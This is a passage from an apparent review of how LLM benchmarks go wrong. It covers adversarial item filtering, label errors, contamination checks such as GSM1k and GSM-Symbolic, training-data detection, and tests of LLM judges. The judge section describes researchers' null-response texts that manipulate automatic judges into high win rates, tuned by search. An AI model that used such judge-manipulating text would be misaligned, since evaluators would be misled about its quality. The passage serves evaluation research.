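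Researchers can also deliberately create items that lower one model's score but not others'. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU questions and found edits that could change the ranking of models. They used small models and 285 questions, so the result shows only that such edits exist.

A second objection applies even if the filter model never appears on the leaderboard. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) accepts that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy but argues for repairing them directly. One of its four criteria for a good benchmark is that it validly tests the full set of relevant language phenomena. Filtering works against this because it removes items that test what the filter model already does well.

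Suppose half of a test is about negation and half about arithmetic. The filter model gets 95% of the negation items right and 60% of the arithmetic items. Its failures are then 11% negation and 89% arithmetic. Now compare two other models whose mistakes are unrelated to the filter's:

| | Negation | Arithmetic | Full test | Filtered test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model C | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 63.9% |
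| Model D | 50% | 70% | 60.0% | 67.8% |

Model D can't handle negation, but it scores higher because the filtered test contains few negation items. These numbers are invented, and the effect could be much smaller with real models, but a filtered score would not reveal it.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the best-controlled experiment on whether such items cover a skill well. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either against a live model or without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets than models trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. Because the experiment studied training data, it is only indirect evidence about tests. But if questions that fool a model were a good sample of the whole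 skill, training on them would be unlikely to make models worse elsewhere.

Le Bras and colleagues found better transfer after training on data filtered with AFLite, but the large gains came on HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on overlapping words. Accuracy on one type of HANS item rose from 28.2% to 46.3%, while results on two broader diagnostic sets changed by less than 3 points in either direction. This pattern is fairly close to the one that Kaushik and colleagues found, although the better transfer seems at odds with it.

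Kiela and colleagues reasonably defend adversarial items by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average case for a system in a critical role. They planned to target several models with different architectures so that a dataset would not fit one model too closely. The worst-case argument is strongest when people create new attacks for each model and report how often those attacks succeed. It is weaker for a fixed set of old failures, because another model may have entirely different worst cases.

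### How filtering concentrates label errors

Shirali and colleagues' result on label noise suggests that filtered sets will also collect items with wrong answer keys. Take 10,000 items of which 2% have wrong keys, and suppose that models appear to fail 95% of those because the key marks their correct answers wrong:

| | Filter model misses 10% of sound items | Filter model misses 2% of sound items |
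|---|---:|---:|
| Mislabelled items kept | 190 | 190 |
| Sound items kept | 980 | 196 |
| Mislabelled share of the new set | 16% | 49% |

With the stronger filter, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 51%. If reviewers catch four out of five bad items and keep all the sound ones, the share of bad items falls from 49% to 16%.

In round 1 of Adversarial NLI, other people who checked the apparent model failures did not confirm 38% of them. This rose to 51% in round 2, against a stronger model, and stayed there in round 3. An unconfirmed failure doesn't always mean the label was wrong, since some sentence pairs are ambiguous and checkers make mistakes. But without the checks, about half the claimed failures in the later rounds would have been doubtful.

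The filtered versions of SNLI show a similar trend. Human accuracy, measured against the dataset's own labels, fell from 88.1% on the original set to 82.3% after filtering with the weakest of three models, to 80.3% with BERT and to 77.8% with RoBERTa. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the filtered items are somewhat harder for people, but wrong or ambiguous labels would produce the same decline.

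A program that selects wrong options for a benchmark can mistakenly include correct ones. After filtering, people answered only 60% of HellaSwag's video-caption items correctly, and the researchers raised this to 94% by replacing realistic "wrong" endings over several rounds. A later audit by Chizhov and colleagues still found more than one correct option in 11.7% of the caption items, compared with 6.2% of the how-to items.

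Filters sometimes remove mislabeled items, though. In a test on artificial data, AFLite removed most of the items whose labels Le Bras and colleagues had flipped. Those items also carried planted clues, which may have made their labels predictable.

Admitting only questions that strong models fail can turn a low error rate among the submitted answers into a high one in the final set. This is most worrying for questions that only specialists can check. The problem could affect Humanity's Last Exam, which Dubrovsky and colleagues describe as written by experts to stay hard even for leading models. Scores on an exam built this way are hard to interpret until independent specialists have checked a random sample of the answers.

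### Models that write questions and attack answers

As models improve, fewer people can write questions that challenge them or check the answers. One response is to let models do both. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) introduces a game in which a model writes questions aimed at its opponent's weaknesses and adjusts them after each round.

In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace the answer key with a standard they call critique-resilient correctness, which counts an answer as correct if no opponent can prove a specific mistake in it. This relies on the fact that checking one alleged error, such as a counterexample to a step in a proof, is often much easier than checking the whole proof.

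The procedure starts with a model writing a question and its own answer. All the other models then look for faults in both. A single proven fault eliminates the question, so a model can't win by asking something impossible or something it can't answer itself. If the question survives, another model answers it, and the writer either accepts the answer or names a specific problem. Models that aren't involved judge the dispute, and people step in when those judges disagree. There are three possible outcomes:

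| What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The writer accepts the answer, or its criticism fails | Win for the answering model |
| The other model gives no answer, or judges uphold a claim that its answer is wrong or too obscure to check | Loss for the answering model |
| The question proves faulty, or nobody can settle the dispute | Dropped, with no effect on scores |

A statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength for each answering model and a difficulty for each question:

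P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of winning when its strength equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its strength is one unit higher. Each question's difficulty is the sum of a part shared by all of its writer's questions and a part specific to that question, so each model also gets a score for how hard the questions it writes are.

In the experiment, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. This gave 352 questions and 2,464 possible pairings of a question with a model that hadn't written it. Human judging took about 90 hours. The resulting ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85 with their scores on three recent mathematics contests. The statistical model, fitted to some of the questions, predicted 92% of outcomes on the rest, compared with 65% for always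 guessing the more common outcome. When GPT-3.5, by far the worst model at answering, replaced people in the final judging, the ranking was almost the same.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect, since almost any sensible benchmark should rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. The four strongest models ended up in a cluster. An answer can also survive criticism without being correct. Only the question's writer criticises the other models' answers, so an answer can win because the question was easy or because the writer missed a mistake. Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately but dropped the idea because the data can't distinguish these cases.

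A check for missed mistakes compared pairs of answers to the same question that nobody had refuted. In 160 of the 3,779 pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The contradiction rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. The low rate among leading models could mean that they agree because they are right, but the comparison would miss any mistakes they share.

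### Items near a model's limit

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for items that a model passes about half the time, rather than items it fails. An item that a model always fails reveals little about how far the model is from solving it, and an item it always passes is similarly uninformative. By the formula above, the information from one try is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so the easier item takes about five times as many tries to give the same information.

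Their method, dynamic boundary evaluation, works like this:

1. Nine reference models try each candidate item 40 times. The item enters the bank if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time.
2. A statistical fit places all the items and models on one difficulty scale.
3. A new model takes the items that reveal most about its current estimated ability, and the estimate changes as results come in.
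4. If the model falls outside the range of the reference models, a search program builds new items for it. The program combines a basic request with features that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection, and favours combinations that the model passes about half the time.
5. The reference models try the new items too, which places them on the existing scale.

Wang and colleagues built banks of 183 to 416 items for four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with a user. Repeating the fit without one reference model barely changed the order of the items. The search gave harder items to stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97.

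They then tested five models from families outside the reference group. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, the model fell outside the range, and the estimates there were less stable. For refusing harmful requests, the strongest reference model scored 1.05 on the scale. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 on the quick adaptive test and 3.60 on the full bank. With newly built items added, these estimates became 3.12 and 3.28 respectively. The reported standard errors for the last two were 0.05 or less, which greatly understates the real uncertainty. The estimates may be unstable partly because the reference models rarely pass items this hard. By the formula, even the strongest would pass an item of difficulty 3.3 only about one time in ten.

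This design addresses two of the problems with filtering. Each model is tested on items suited to its own level, and an item with a wrong answer key will often drop out because every model fails it nearly every time. But an inconsistent judge can also produce a pass rate near 50%, and the search would then record the judge's noise as the limit of the model's ability. Language models judge three of the method's four behaviours, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated trials don't remove a judge's systematic bias.

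## Experiments comparing public items with new, hidden or reworded ones

A high score on a public benchmark may reflect the ability being tested, or it may come from contamination or from releasing whichever version of a model happened to score best. To separate these explanations, researchers give models new items that need the same skill and see whether the scores fall. Others keep the old items and change only the surface, such as names, numbers or wording. Either way the result is a gap with several possible causes:

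old score − new score = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + chance

The experiment measures only the gap between scores on old and new items. If the new items are a little harder, scores fall even for models that never saw the old ones. Chance can also produce sizeable gaps. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the gap is 1.6 points with 1,319 old items and 1,205 new ones. With only 100 old items, it is at least 4 points, however many new ones there are. Changing an item's surface details may also alter the correct answer or make the question ambiguous.

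### Newly written twins of a public test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a twin of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and called it GSM1k. They worked hard to match the difficulty:

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that takes the same number of steps. They used no language models.
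2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the intended answer. The team dropped any problem on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108.
3. A final audit left 1,375. The team then removed 170 more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

When people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Annotators solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, although models that old are too weak for this check to be very informative.

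Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores fell for almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The models whose scores fell could still do mathematics; Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but solved more than half of the new problems.

A model that scores as well on new problems as on public ones may still have seen the public ones in training. If it can solve 95% of new problems, it has at most 5 points to gain from memorising old ones. Zhang and colleagues suspected something like this with Mistral Large, because it was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on new problems, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just one model.

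Zhang and colleagues also tested whether memorisation explains the gaps. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has seen, so they compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test items with the size of its drop. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K items, assigned the items high probabilities, but their scores barely dropped. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the items fairly low probabilities. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scores reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about the solutions. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark, or by choosing among versions of a model according to their benchmark scores.

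### The same problems with new names and numbers

Writing a matching question for each public one by hand takes a lot of work. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with variables and set conditions to keep each answer a whole number. They then generated 50 variants of each question, making 50 tests of 100 items each, and ran 25 models on them.

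Most models scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Scores also differed from one set of variants to another, by over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%, came from a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one item, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

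Critics have disputed each of these findings. The spread between sets is the easiest to explain. A model with 80% accuracy would, by chance alone, show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets of 100 items, which is more than Mirzadeh and colleagues observed. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, makes this argument and also tests whether the drops in accuracy are statistically significant. Only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants when tested individually, and one did significantly better. The results for all 25 models together are weak evidence of a real decline.

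The same analysis found that the variants may be harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question has 62 toys, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. For this template, the estimated chance that Phi-3.5-mini gets all the sums right was 86.6% with numbers like the original's and 82.1% with the template's. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

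Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants, which is a more sensitive test. They found significant drops in 8 models, without correcting for testing 20 at once. They confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and when they controlled for this, 4 of the 8 drops were no longer significant. They also reworded the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, two of which had the model write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. For 5 of the 8 models, the drop lost significance under all four. Only two models had a drop that they could attribute purely to learned patterns.

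These critiques weaken the claim about reasoning more than the claim that the old scores were inflated. With only 100 original questions, a true drop of 4 or 5 points will often fail to reach significance, so a non-significant result for one model is weak evidence that its score didn't fall. But most of the models scored lower, and larger numbers plausibly explain part of the drop. GSM1k is better evidence of inflation because Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers and used over ten times as many original items.

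The GSM-NoOp drops were far too large to be chance, but their cause is disputed. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the items, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting clauses for 945 questions. On these questions, the drop was close to the original one. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved 117. It rejected, for example, a clause saying that an item cost €12 last month, since a solver might reasonably wonder which price to use. On the 117 approved questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

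Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much of the effect in these models. However, a clause that misleads language models may look relevant to the model doing the checking for the same reason, and the filter would then remove exactly the items on which models go wrong. A second model approved 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, but no human checked the labels. The post's explanation also fits some items better than others. A solver might reasonably be unsure which of two prices to use, but a kiwi's small size is not a good reason to leave it out of the count.

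### Rewording that should leave the answer unchanged

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchDrift, a program that rewords whole problems. One language model generates the new versions, which may change the style, swap the names of things, present the problem as a chef or a farmer would, or reorganise the text. A second model discards any version that it judges would lead a fresh reader to a different answer. The model under test answers the original and all the surviving versions, about 20 per problem on average, and a third model grades the answers. Thakur and colleagues call a change from right to wrong, or the reverse, "drift", but "flip" is clearer here because the grader and its criteria stay the same.

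They tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. For each model they reported the usual score, a worst case that counts a problem only if the model gets every version right, and a best case that counts it if the model gets at least one version right. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the best and worst cases were 74.7 points apart. These are four of the models on GSM8K:

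| | Worst case | Usual score | Best case | Share of right answers lost in the worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% |

Rewording a problem can raise or lower a model's score because it makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. For example, rewriting a problem in mathematical symbols made 25.3% of right answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right. At those rates, a model with 90% accuracy would lose 23 points and gain 2, while a model with 30% accuracy would lose 8 and gain 14. The stronger model loses more overall only because it starts with more right answers.

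Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. On GSM8K, however, the stronger models lost a smaller share of their right answers (last column, calculated from the paper's figures), which suggests otherwise. The worst case is also a very strict measure because it requires a right answer to every version of a question. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 versions right would get all of them right only 36% of the time. The best case is very lenient because it requires only one right answer. On MMLU, whose questions have four options, someone who guessed afresh on each of 20 versions would almost always be right at least once, so a right answer that appears only after rewording is poor evidence there of hidden knowledge.

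The results for individual rewordings are easier to interpret. The models lost 48.9% of their right answers when problems were broken into a series of smaller questions, but only 11.7% when blank space was added. The most damaging rewordings were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. This might mean that some forms are hard for all of them, but the correlation would be just as high if some rewordings often left out necessary information. In the printed example, a problem about the thickness of books is broken into questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The example is abridged, but if the full version omitted the measurements, the reply was correct.

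No person checked the reworded problems or the judge's verdicts, which Thakur and colleagues call the most important open question about their exact numbers. They did swap the models in the three supporting roles. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed, but the average share of problems where a model lost a right answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. Small grading errors add up over so many versions. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, independently each time, a model that gets all 20 versions right will appear to fail at least one of them on 18% of problems. Checking a few hundred flips by hand could settle much of this. The tested models are also fairly small, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, so the numbers may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

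### Detecting exposure without new items

Evaluators would not need new items if they could tell from a model which existing ones it had been trained on. The usual approach, membership inference, looks for signs in a model's outputs that a text was in its training data. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), recent research shows that this is inherently hard for language models, which train on enormous collections of text and usually process each text only once.

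*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that measured how hard it is to tell whether a model was trained on a given file of computer code. Entrants received two versions of StarCoder2, a code model with public training data, and had full access to the model's internals. They also received files that the model had trained on and files it had not. The organisers removed easy clues by training a classifier on word counts and keeping only the files it got wrong, a form of adversarial filtering. They then tested the entries on files and a second model, Mellum, that the entrants had not seen.

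The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen training file a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen file. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

| | StarCoder2-3B | Mellum |
|---|---:|---:|
| SERSEM, the winner | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| Other entry and three standard methods | 0.563–0.597 | 0.568–0.613 |

The standard methods rely mainly on the probability the model assigns to the text, and they were barely better than guessing. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable code and more to things that individual programmers write, such as comments and long names. It also examines the model's internal activity. SERSEM worked almost as well on the second model, which is encouraging, although there were only two entries.

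An area of 0.77 is still too low to conclude that a model has seen a particular item. If the detector's scores for seen and unseen files follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen files catches only about 10% of the seen ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 files of which 100 had leaked, it would flag about 10 leaked files and 9 that hadn't leaked. SERSEM also needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. Even a perfect detector would show only which items a model had seen. The Llemma models had seen some GSM8K items and gained almost nothing from them, so estimating how much exposure inflates scores still requires a comparison with fresh items.

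### What it costs to protect a test

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's publishers put in its files. Companies that collect training data can search for the code and exclude any document that contains it. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, includes one in the description of its data. Adding a canary string takes almost no effort, but it works only if data collectors cooperate, and only for copies that still contain the code. People who paste a question into a forum will probably not include it.

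Publishers can also release the questions without revealing the true answers. Ishida and colleagues (2025) proposed giving each question several correct answers and publishing just one of them, chosen at random. For example, a question might be "Multiply 7 by 8, then add either 0 or 1 at random." Both 56 and 57 are correct, but the published key contains only one of them. A model that multiplies perfectly will match the key about half the time. On 200 such questions, its chance of matching 60% or more is about 0.3%, so a score that high strongly suggests that the model was exposed to the key.

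Anyone can run this test, and it needs no secret items, but it halves the scores of models that haven't cheated. Two such models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score about 45% and 40%, and by a rough calculation, separating them as clearly as before takes about eight times as many questions. The test also misses some cheating. A model with a true accuracy of 60% should score 30%, and memorising part of the answer key could raise this to 50% without exceeding the ceiling. The questions must also still make sense with a random step added, which is easy in arithmetic and harder for an essay.

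Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic can generate endless new items, so no item has to appear twice. The dispute over large numbers shows that someone has to check whether the variants are as hard as the originals. Zhang and colleagues point out that the variants cover only a tiny part of all possible problems. If the templates are public, developers can also use them to generate as much matching training data as they like.

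Dated items avoid some of these problems. LiveCodeBench records when each of its programming-contest problems appeared, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training data ended. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions with new ones based on recent material. The organisers have to keep finding and checking new items, and users have to trust the training cutoff that each developer states. Scores from different months are also hard to compare. If the new items are 5 points harder, a model that is 3 points better than last month's leader will appear 2 points worse. Rerunning the old models on the new items fixes this, if they are still available.

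In principle, private tests keep their items stable and out of training data. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, publishes its method and 10 to 20 unused grammar examples per language but none of the scored items. *QuArch* (2025), a set of questions about computer architecture, restricts access to its items, encrypts the answers on disk and requires users to run the judge on a service that won't train on what it receives. It also requires every model on its leaderboard to be tested on a hidden subset.

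Even these items aren't completely private, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company. Zhang and colleagues thought companies typically don't train on such data, but they held back some extra problems in case they were wrong. *M-GATE* does not rotate its items and acknowledges that this leaves some exposure. It also offers to test unreleased models by arrangement. That could bring back the problem of repeated attempts that Blum and Hardt studied, unless the organisers limit how often a company can try.

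Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Researchers discovered the weak tests in SWE-bench Verified because they could read and run them. *M-GATE* argues that readers can trust its scores without seeing the items because its judges agree with professional annotators and another team could build a similar set. This is reasonable evidence about the judges and the method, but it doesn't show whether a particular item is faulty. An independent audit of the items under a confidentiality agreement would help, as would a deadline for publishing them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%, so that secrecy would last only while the test was useful.

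*L2-Bench* publishes 1,000 items with their rubrics and reference answers, and holds back others drawn from the same distribution for later audits. Outsiders can look for errors in the public items, and the organisers can compare scores on the two sets, as GSM1k did, whenever they suspect contamination. They don't have to write new items years later and try to match the difficulty of the old ones. This seems the best compromise for most new benchmarks, but the hidden set has to be large. At about 80% accuracy, each set needs roughly 1,400 items before a 3-point gap can be distinguished from chance.

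## Experiments that give judges empty or wrong answers

New and hidden items stop memorised answers from earning points, but a judge that accepts bad answers will accept them on new items as well. The simplest check is to give the judge null responses as a control. These are answers that ignore the question, such as an empty reply or the same text for every item, and a sound judge should give them almost no credit. No expert has to label them, because they are designed to be bad. The right score isn't always zero, since answering "B" every time gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Where models carry out tasks, an agent that does nothing can serve as the same control.

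### One fixed text for every instruction

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a set of 805 instructions for chatbots. For each instruction, a judge compares the model's answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one, and the leaderboard shows each model's win rate. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted programs that return the same text for every instruction. Simple texts, such as "Pick me!" and assurances that the response was accurate, relevant and complete, won less than 1% of the time.

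They then submitted a text that still contained no answer but interfered with how the judge read its own prompt. A search program tuned a second version of it. They also tried both on Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 instructions and uses win rates too, and on MT-Bench, where the judge gives marks from 1 to 10:

| | Best verified model in 2024 | Null response, handwritten | Null response, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
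| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 51.3% | 59.5% | 76.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate because judges tend to favour long answers. A statistical model estimates how often an answer would have won if both answers had been the same length. This adjustment compensated for the null response's short length, raising its score by 17 points for the handwritten text and almost 10 for the tuned one. Length control corrects only for length bias and counts any remaining preference as quality, so it does not protect against a text that wins for some other bad reason.

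Keeping the instructions secret would not have helped either, because the search program tuned the text on instructions from a different, public dataset. It did need the format of the judge's prompt and repeated access to the judge, so organisers who keep only the instructions secret do not prevent this method from working.

The judge in all these tests was GPT-4-1106-preview, a model from 2023, so we can't tell from the scores how a current judge would respond. Anyone who read the winning submission would have noticed that it wasn't an answer. Zheng and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept, but warn that a determined cheater could have a language model write something harder to spot.

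### Replying "Yes" to quiz questions

A judge can also pass null responses that nobody designed to fool it. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven language models as judges on 400 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The judge receives the question, a list of acceptable answers and the reply, and marks the reply "correct" or "incorrect". This is one of the easiest judging tasks, and individual people agreed with the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time.

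For each question, the judges also graded four dummy replies: "Yes", "Sure", the question repeated, and one of the acceptable answers copied word for word. Judges mostly rejected the repeated question but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure", and some even rejected the copied answer. Llama-2 70B accepted a significant number of the dummies, although its agreement with people on real replies was a respectable 0.69 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The best judges scored 0.88.

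Thakur and colleagues suspect that when a reply has nothing to do with the question, a judge may instead grade one of the acceptable answers in its prompt, but they say this needs more research. They also estimated how lenient each judge was. In their model, a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P, and otherwise marks the reply correct with probability L. For Llama-2 70B, P was 0.66 and L was 0.99. This implies a false pass rate of 0.34 × 0.99, or about 34%, and a false fail rate of 0.34 × 0.01, or about 0.3%. For GPT-4 Turbo, P was 0.87 and L was 0.69, so the two rates are about 9% and 4%.

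Judges that can spot an irrelevant reply may still miss a subtle error. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of replies that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were correct but incomplete. One example lists the Tudor monarchs with "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Many quizmasters would accept that answer, so some of these apparent errors may reflect a strict human standard.

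### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

To test harder cases, researchers need answers that look good and are known to be bad. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a set of 419 answer pairs called LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They made the largest group of misleading pairs like this:

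1. Take an instruction and find another in the same dataset that is similar but asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction. This is the good answer.
3. Take an answer to the other instruction from a stronger source, such as ChatGPT or a person. It is often more polished, but it answers the wrong request.
4. Show the pair to four judges built on ChatGPT, in both orders, and drop it if most of the eight verdicts are right.
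5. Check the remaining pairs by hand, and correct or discard any without a clearly better answer.

For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or the bad answer, or the researchers wrote the pair themselves. In total, the set has 319 misleading pairs and 100 ordinary ones from existing datasets. Experts agreed on the better answer 94% of the time. On two earlier sets, where the labels recorded people's preferences, annotators had agreed only 63% and 66% of the time, so a judge's disagreement with those labels may only reflect differences in taste.

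With a plain prompt, GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 82.8% when the prompt included some general rules and had it write its own criteria and answer before judging. Judges built on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon scored below chance on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT's score is low partly because step 4 removed pairs that it got right. BERT scored zero on the first round of Adversarial NLI for a similar reason. All these judges date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the method of building the pairs is still useful.

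### Right and wrong answers from one model

LLMBar tests whether a judge notices that an answer ignores the request. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which both answers address the question but one contains a mistake. The researchers took hard questions with checkable answers from existing benchmarks and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. When GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to a question, they paired one of each, which produced 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely on differences in style.

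Some of the "wrong" answers were right answers in a format that the benchmark's grader didn't recognise. A judge could have spotted these by their format alone, or lost a point for correctly calling them right. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check every answer and discarded those on which it disagreed with the grader.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and got the point only if its two verdicts together favoured the right answer:

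| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 80.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, did far better on reasoning and coding but gained little on knowledge. This makes sense, because a judge can't deduce a fact it never learned, however long it reasons. The o3-mini results are from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 80.9% is not a ceiling for judges today.

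Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a guessing rate of 50%, which is too high for some kinds of guessing. A judge that flips a coin for each verdict is right in both orders only 25% of the time, and a judge that always picks the answer shown first is never right in both orders. PandaLM, a small model trained for judging, scored 13.1%, probably because it contradicted itself when the order changed, not because it preferred wrong answers.

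JudgeBench is also harder for the model that wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o didn't score higher on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), apparently because Claude's mistakes are harder for any judge to find. A company that uses one model to both generate and judge answers can therefore expect its judge to be weakest on those answers.

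Overall, models judged the pairs about as well as they solved the questions, of which GPT-4o solved 54.6% and Claude 64.6%. But the two rates differed more within subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding questions and judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly. A high score on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge code well.

### Two copies of the same answer

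A judge that compares answers should return a tie when the two are identical. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call any other verdict on identical answers "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor produces in the dark. A judge that always returns a tie would pass this test but be useless, so they also tested whether each judge could pick the better of two different answers, and required it to pass both tests.

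They used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public set of answers already labelled as better or worse. Each judge worked once with a neutral rubric and once with a strict one:

| Judge and rubric | Preferred one of two copies | Picked the better answer | Called a tie | Picked the worse answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 0.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 32.8% | 7.8% |
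| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

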